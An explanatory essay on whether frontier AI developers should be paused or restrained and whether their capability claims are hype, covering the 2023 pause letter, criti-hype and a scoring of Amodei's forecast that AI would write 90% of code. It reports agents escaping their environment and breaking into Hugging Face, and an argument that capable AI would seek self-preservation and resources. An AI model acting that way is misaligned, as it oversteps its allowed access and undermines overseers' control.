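# Whether AI developers should be stopped, and whether their capability claims are hype

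## What AI companies say they will build, and what stopping them could mean

Frontier companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main products are language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. The companies say they will soon build systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of work, and some of their own leaders and researchers say such systems could be catastrophic. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians want governments to stop the companies, or at least slow them down. Critics reply that the goals are out of reach and that the talk about them is marketing. Some of these critics still want to restrain the companies, even though they doubt the companies can build what they describe.

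### What the companies say they are building

The usual name for the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On a looser reading, the AI need only do most such work at least as well as people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is harder to test because it names no tasks. The charter's definition at least refers to the labour market, but the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, observe that once a machine automates a task, the task loses much of its value and people turn to other work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,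 published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes something close to it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. Warnings about human extinction mostly concern superintelligence, whereas AI that is only as good as an accountant at accounting threatens the accountant's job.

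Many at the frontier companies expect to get there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successor, and the successor helps to build the next. People use the term for different amounts of automation, so those who disagree about whether it has begun may still agree about the facts. Scientific American describes it as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he writes is already starting to happen across the industry. In a January 2026 essay excerpted by Lockwood, he put the stricter version, in which AI builds its successor autonomously, at possibly one to two years away. Reuters reported in *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) that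 some executives put recursive self-improvement three to five years off.

As of December 2026, people use language models largely through agents. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as an ordinary computer program that sends a language model a goal and a description of the current state, asks for the next step, carries it out, records what happened and repeats the process (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, 2026). Millions of software developers use agents every day. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which brought large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly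 talking about the arrival of AGI. Within a week of the release, OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

The agents do much worse at work that can't be checked automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had agents attempt open-ended AI research and gave the papers to expert reviewers, who rejected them without hesitation. The researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

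### Three senses of "hype"

Someone who calls a capability claim hype may mean that it is false, that it is exaggerated, or that the speaker would make it whether or not it were true. A claim can be hype in one of these senses and not in the others. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, then its newest model, had scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. If the score was accurate, the claim was not false. But anyone who took the score to show that GPT-4 could nearly do a lawyer's job was exaggerating because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the exam rewards recalling subject matter, which language models do well, and tests little of what practising law requires. OpenAI also had a reason to publicise a high score whether or not it was accurate, because it sells access to its models, but that reason doesn't show whether the score was right.

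Falsehood is the easiest of these charges to check when the claim is about an existing model. Nobody can check a claim about the future until its date arrives, and some claims have no date. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned policymakers that no one can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that investors and the media reward hype about it. Checking for exaggeration requires comparing a measurement with the conclusion someone else drew from it.

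The charge that a speaker does not care about the truth is the hardest to settle, since a sincere belief may also be profitable. The business analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the companies' calls to slow down may be sincere, even though a slowdown would also help them strategically. Altman's record is similarly hard to interpret. In 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress left that threat out and listed privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity among the areas of concern. The early date of the warning counts against the idea that it was invented to sell a product, but its later omission suggests that Altman adapts the message to the audience.

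### What "stopping" covers

Pacing means slowing how fast capabilities improve without halting work. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to safeguard and align them (alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Other versions would slow development much more. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, stretching development that might otherwise take a year to "maybe a decade or so".

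A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability. One company can pause alone, as OpenAI did with parts of its frontier work after the Hugging Face break-in. Several companies can also agree in advance on what will make them pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause each time a model fails. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

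Press reports often treat pacing and pausing as the same thing. Reuters wrote in September 2026 that the heads of the leading companies had called for a pause, although Amodei's essay explicitly says that pacing does not mean halting model training. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had earlier written that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. Wanting that option is weaker than wanting a pause, and the campaign group ControlAI titled its response *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*.

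Either measure faces the problem that other countries may not join in. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says "We can't pause" because China won't.

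A prohibition bans building a class of AI systems until stated conditions are met, however long that takes. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Public buy-in seemed far off at the time. In a US poll published alongside the statement, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll and campaigns for the ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban in Congress in September 2026, according to the newsletter *AI #185: Preference Cascade*.

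The last option is for authorities to enforce existing law against particular conduct, which requires no view about superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, asks why nobody is pursuing criminal liability against OpenAI for running agents that it knew would probably commit crimes, and wants Congress to open a public inquiry. Bessent's objection has little force here, because a country can prosecute a break-in without waiting for China to do the same.

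### The argument for stopping, and where the hype charge lands

The case for stopping AI developers altogether usually has this shape:

1. People can build superintelligent AI.
2. They can build it soon.
3. They would probably not be able to control it.
4. So they should stop building it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues for premises similar to these three. For premise 1, he assumes that evolution did not bring humans close to the highest possible intelligence, and that thinking is information processing, which a computer can do as well as a brain. He supports premise 2 with the speed of recent progress and the prospect of recursive self-improvement. For premise 3, he argues on theoretical grounds that a very capable machine could have almost any final goal, and that nearly any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself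 and acquire resources. As evidence, he adds that present systems already misbehave in ways their developers have tried to remove.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion still requires a view about how much risk is too much. Häggström borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström points out that such a figure cannot be applied separately to each new model, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%. Even a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström does not base his case on that calculation, since decision theorists disagree about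 multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These are personal judgements, and Häggström concedes that no reliable estimate exists.

The charge of hype applies mainly to premise 2, which Häggström also considers by far the most open to reasonable debate. To Vima reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence. If LeCun is right, the companies are taking the wrong approach, but another approach may work, so premise 1 is not refuted. Newport doubts premise 1 as well. A reader who works on the safety of superintelligence replied to Newport under *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, agreeing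 that language models do not lead to superintelligence and that it is not imminent, but denying that either point is a reason to stop talking about it. Without premise 2, the argument is no longer urgent, but it still supports preparing.

The charge that the companies would say such things anyway does not by itself rebut any of the premises. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares the companies to a carmaker that announces its pickup trucks may burst into flames and says it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He means to show how absurd the announcements are, but a regulator who heard the carmaker would want to test the trucks, whatever had prompted the announcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar answer in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.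 They argue that we can learn something from executives' motives about how far to trust executives, but very little about how smart machines would behave.

### Four positions

What people believe about the premises does not fix what they want done.

- Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence is achievable and that rushing to build it is likely to kill everyone. They want the world to put a stop to the race.
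- Amodei thinks that AI is approaching dangerous levels of capability and that its developers could lose control of it. He wants them to slow down without halting, because he also expects great benefits and does not want to leave the technology to authoritarian governments.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, takes time, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that drastic measures against it would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology, a view that Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintains unless some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement intervenes.
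- Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build superintelligence. He wants to restrain them anyway, because he regards the experiments they run in pursuit of it as reckless and blames one of them for the Hugging Face break-in.

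## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the reply that it fed the hype

Before Newport, Gary Marcus also wanted the companies restrained while doubting what they say they can build. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of the companies' claims, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March 2023. In it, the institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter. Within days, critics complained that it advertised the companies it was meant to restrain.

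### What the institute asked for

The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check the work. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), other AI research could continue, and people could keep using products already on the market. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm that AI causes.

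The institute argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and that nobody could be confident about systems their own creators did not understand. This argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. The institute also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and said that point had come.

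The threshold was the weakest part of the proposal. The institute's FAQs referred to models "larger than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company could check whether a new model was larger. Marcus raised this problem in *A temporary pause on training* on the day he signed. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, made a similar complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

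### Who signed, and what they believed

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign, as Communications of the ACM noted. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but named no measure that any company would have to take.

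Musk's signature was easy to criticize. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann called it "deeply hypocritical" for Musk to sign, given how hard Tesla had fought accountability for its self-driving software. Grimmelmann still thought a pause was a good idea.

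Some people who signed the letter did not expect AI to kill everyone. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of an actual six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The respondents agreed that companies were releasing poorly understood models too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice. The sample is small, and people who took part may differ from those who did not, but it is enough to show that people with very different beliefs signed the letter.

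In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus wrote that he did not think language models were close to AGI, but feared them because they were unreliable and companies were deploying them everywhere with almost no regulation. In *I am not afraid of robots*, he admitted that the letter was "too hypey" about AGI and that he had signed it anyway. He would have preferred a temporary ban on wide deployment, with new systems released in phases and tested for safety as medicines are. But about 30 prominent people had already signed the letter by the time he saw it, and he thought a coalition mattered more than his own wording.

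### Six months later

No general pause followed. In September 2023 Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, said in Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause but had wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down.

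He could point to some success on that more modest aim. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT had been alarming people since the previous November. But Marcus, in a statement published with the list, saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities, no new laws, and no commitment from any major company to transparency about its training data.

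### Criti-hype

Some of the harshest critics of the letter also wanted to regulate AI. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered with a statement. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had already proposed. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also thought the hype drew attention to imagined digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms of AI to the people and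 corporations who deploy it and calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint in more detail in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger in the letter, they named a related problem that they considered real:

- The institute feared floods of machine-made propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, and worried more about people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.
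- The institute asked whether we should automate away all jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, which had already used artists' work without paying for it.
- The institute feared losing control of civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to chatbots that attackers could already trick into leaking data, and warned that hacked assistants might one day shut down systems.

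They called the letter an example of "criti-hype". The term comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* is about his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Criti-hype is criticism that repeats a product's marketing claims and turns the promises into threats. For example, a seller says that a machine will do everyone's job, and a critic repeats the claim as a warning, though neither has checked whether the machine can do it.

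The charge of hype fits at least one sentence of the letter. The institute wrote that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with GPT-4 by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, the institute read too much into GPT-4's exam scores, and so exaggerated what AI systems could do.

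But the institute wanted to pause the training of GPT-4's successors, and even if it overrated GPT-4, that doesn't tell us what they would be able to do. The charge also doesn't apply to Marcus, who thought poorly of the models and still wanted the pause. His argument is stronger the less reliable the models are.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a pause could work. Language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how had already spread, and people could run a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model on a 2020 laptop. This is a strong objection to containing models like LLaMA, but a weaker one to pausing the largest training runs, because these need huge numbers of specialised chips. Tegmark noted that few companies make the chips and that the data centres are visible from space. A pause would still have done nothing about models already in use, which Narayanan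 and Kapoor preferred to regulate through product safety and consumer protection law.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The criti-hype charge rests partly on the claim that people who worry about extinction worry less about what AI is doing now. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* describes two ways this could happen. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The idea also lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among the harms that deserve attention instead.

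Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, challenge the claim step by step. It holds only if the supposed effects exist, talk of extinction causes them, and they draw effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs, since measures against biased training data may do little to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral in this dispute, but readers can check each step of their argument.

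The only direct test so far concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for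 multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the third experiment.

Five headlines are little exposure, however, and the critics worry mostly about governments and funders. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question. The evidence on institutions is thinner and more mixed. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) reports that in September 2023 the British government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics without announcing it, while a new taskforce was hiring AI safety researchers. This comes closer to real displacement than anything in the surveys, but it is one case, and the government may have had other reasons.

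Marcus thought it was a mistake to choose between risks. He wrote that nobody stops studying cancer because people also die in car accidents, and that critics who disliked GPT-4 had missed a chance to oppose more powerful versions of it.

### What a motive can show

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies spread talk of extinction on purpose because it helps them. He compares them with the tobacco industry, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and settled on a strategy of calling for more research whenever scientists found harm. He thinks AI executives are doing something new by drawing attention to enormous future risks, so that present ones look small and only the companies building the technology seem able to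 manage it. As evidence, he points out that the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse, but that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was warning of extinction by September 2023 and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The order of events fits his account, but it would also fit ordinary lobbying combined with a sincere change of mind.

Westerstrand and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that an honest contribution to public debate must be true, sincere and right by the norms that apply to it. They conclude that the extinction argument often fails on sincerity. Altman warned about AGI while running a company whose mission is to build it, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European law while Altman publicly called for regulation. But they concede that some speakers probably mean what they say, and that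 nobody can be sure who is sincere without access to the speakers' motives.

Suppose that all of them are insincere. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows what would follow. Let a reader start with a 10% belief that a company's technology is seriously dangerous. If the danger is real, there is an 80% chance that the company will issue a warning. Because warnings attract investors, there is also an 80% chance that it will do so if the danger is not real. Once the company has issued its warning, the probability of danger is

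(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.10.

The reader is back at 10%. The warning is no evidence of danger, but it is no evidence of safety either, and a reader who now drops to zero has made a mistake. The result depends on how much likelier the company is to speak up when the danger is real:

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Probability of danger after a warning |
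|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 40% | 80% | 5% |

In the second row, the company exaggerates but still responds to the facts. In the third, warnings hurt the company, so it seldom issues one without good reason. A warning is evidence against the danger only in the last row, where the company is more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear. That could happen if firms with weak products need dramatic talk more than firms with strong ones, but a critic would have to show this, because a profit motive alone supports at most the first row.

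To move from 10%, the reader needs evidence that does not depend on the company's word. Suppose outside researchers run a test that finds dangerous behaviour 70% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. A positive result would raise the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 44%.

Kayser-Bril also argues that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 kept to it, implying that someone who believed the warning would have stopped. But one signatory, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies do not trust one another to keep it. If competition pushes companies to carry on whether or not they believe the warning, then carrying on is weak evidence of what they believe.

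Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that the warnings are also older than the companies. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that humans would lose control to machines that outsmarted them. These early warnings, like Altman's own in 2015, suggest that the companies did not invent the idea to sell chatbots. The idea could still be wrong, since people with nothing to gain also make mistakes, and Turing had no language model to test in 1951.

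The companies' behaviour also fits poorly with the theory that the whole industry profits from fear. Most heads of the largest technology firms have played down the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has earned more from AI than almost any other, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic in public in 2024, as their companies grew. Critics have since revived the charge, and some dismiss the companies' 2026 calls for a slowdown as a sales pitch.

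Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. It would have set binding safety rules for the largest models. If the companies had wanted lawmakers to regulate distant catastrophes instead of present harms, they should have welcomed it. Their opposition is easier to explain if they wanted no binding rules of either kind, and OpenAI's lobbying in Europe suggests the same. Their leaders may still have believed the warnings, because they could fear their own technology and also fear that their company would be the only one that had to slow down.

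## Forecasts with dates: AI writing 90% of code

Outsiders can check a dated forecast once the date has passed, even though they cannot check what a company's executives privately believe. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing nearly all of it within twelve. Both dates have passed, but people still disagree about whether he was right, mostly because he did not say whose code he meant.

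### What Amodei said

In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and expects to be there "in three to six months". He is less certain about the next step, saying only that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". A picture caption in Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, omits this uncertainty and has Amodei saying that AI will be writing all code in a year.

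Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program is for, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they had such work to do. He thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" too, in programming and in every other industry, but gave no date.

A fair way to score a forecast is to use the latest date the speaker gave and the meaning listeners would have understood at the time, even if the speaker later offers a different one. A forecast hedged with "may" or "probably" still counts as a miss if it doesn't come true, though a more forgivable one. By this rule, Amodei had until 10 September 2025 for the 90% and until 10 March 2026 for the rest.

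### Whose code, and which lines

"The code" could mean code written at Anthropic, at leading technology companies, or everywhere. It could also mean every line a machine produces, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, or only the lines programmers merge into a shared codebase.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assessed the forecast a little over seven months after it was made. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, chose what it considered the charitable reading and looked only at Anthropic. From public statements and private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the merged lines of code there, although a minority of teams had reached 90%. If one counted every script that was at all useful, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but that was hard to measure.

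Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood objected to this more than to the missed date, and concluded that people should not put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even about his own company, unless something more official backs them up. The forecast may have been an honest mistake, but Amodei's defence of it comes closer to hype, in the sense of a claim made whether or not it is true.

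The forecast had clearly failed by September 2025 on the wider readings. AI generated 50% of Google's new code that autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also judged at six months that the forecast had not come true, but noted that AI's share would be hard to measure across whole industries. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast, it gave the forecast an F.

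By the second deadline, Anthropic's people were giving different figures. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of code across the company. A product announcement, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, puts the share written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90%, which could mean that a person wrote much of that code. The best figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026.

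In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast and two months after AI might have been writing "essentially all" of the code, Anthropic could show that AI wrote a little over 80% of the lines merged into its own code. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its software cannot trace every line, and some of the untraced lines came from automatic tools, not people. Its leaders estimate 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would take nine to fifteen months to come true, so for merged lines even that guess may have been slightly early.

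Nobody has measured AI's share of code worldwide. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and ran it on 80 million contributions to GitHub, the site where most programmers store their code. At the end of 2024, shortly before Amodei spoke, AI wrote about 30% of the functions from contributors in the United States, 24% in Germany and 12% in China. A 2026 survey by the software company JetBrains, reported by Cross (2026) in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, put AI's share of new code at 47%. Counting directly is difficult because agents often leave no obvious trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that a search for Claude Code's own accounts undercounts its use thirtyfold.

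Measured by volume, the share could be much higher than 47%. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, but 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. If people were committing no more than in 2025, machines would account for over 90% of the new total. But a commit can be trivial, and many of these may belong to projects that nobody will ever use. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the writer says he had expected the twelve-month forecast to look laughable. When the date came, he thought that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines, and that Amodei had been too facile rather than simply wrong.

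| Whose code | 90% by September 2025 | "Essentially all" by March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged at Anthropic | Missed (about 50%) | Probably missed | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| All code at Anthropic, including scripts | Possibly met | Unclear | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate |
| New code at Google | Missed (50%) | Missed | 75% (April 2026) |
| New code worldwide | Missed | Missed on surveys, unclear by volume | 47%, by developers' estimates |

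In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote only that AI was "writing most of the code at major AI companies", which the figures from Anthropic and Google support. If he had predicted in March 2025 that this would take a little over a year, he would have been right, and most programmers would still have been surprised.

### Why share of code is not productivity

Even if AI did write 90% of code, that figure would not measure how much faster people make software. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that a programmer who moved to 30% AI-written code made only 2.4% more commits per quarter.

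One reason is that AI lets programmers produce low-value code with very little effort. Suppose a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day now produces 1,000, of which AI writes 900, or 90%. If the AI's lines are mostly for dashboards and one-off scripts, and each is worth a tenth of an old line, the day's work is worth 100 + 90 = 190 old lines, which is less than double. Redwood similarly guessed that even if AI really had written 90% of Anthropic's code in 2025, engineers would have been less than twice as productive.

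Programmers also do much besides write code. If writing code takes 40% of the week and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% still takes just as long, so the programmer can get at most about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as much done. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 700 companies using records of 300 million work events up to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its lines of code rose by 30% and its pull requests (batches of code that a programmer submits for review) by 23%. The number of tasks and projects it finished barely rose, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code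 was held up at review, where colleagues took longer to check it, left more comments and sent more of it back.

Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and that human review has become a bottleneck.

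### METR's trial, and what changed afterwards

The most direct way to measure productivity is to have people do the same kind of work with and without AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran such an experiment between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each and strict standards for new contributions.

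The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task. On heads, so to speak, the developer could use any AI tool, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On tails, the developer could use none. Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not make itself look good by producing more code or splitting one task into several. The quantity of interest was

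S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1.

Developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact AI increased the time by 19%, so a task that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 2% to 39%. Experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

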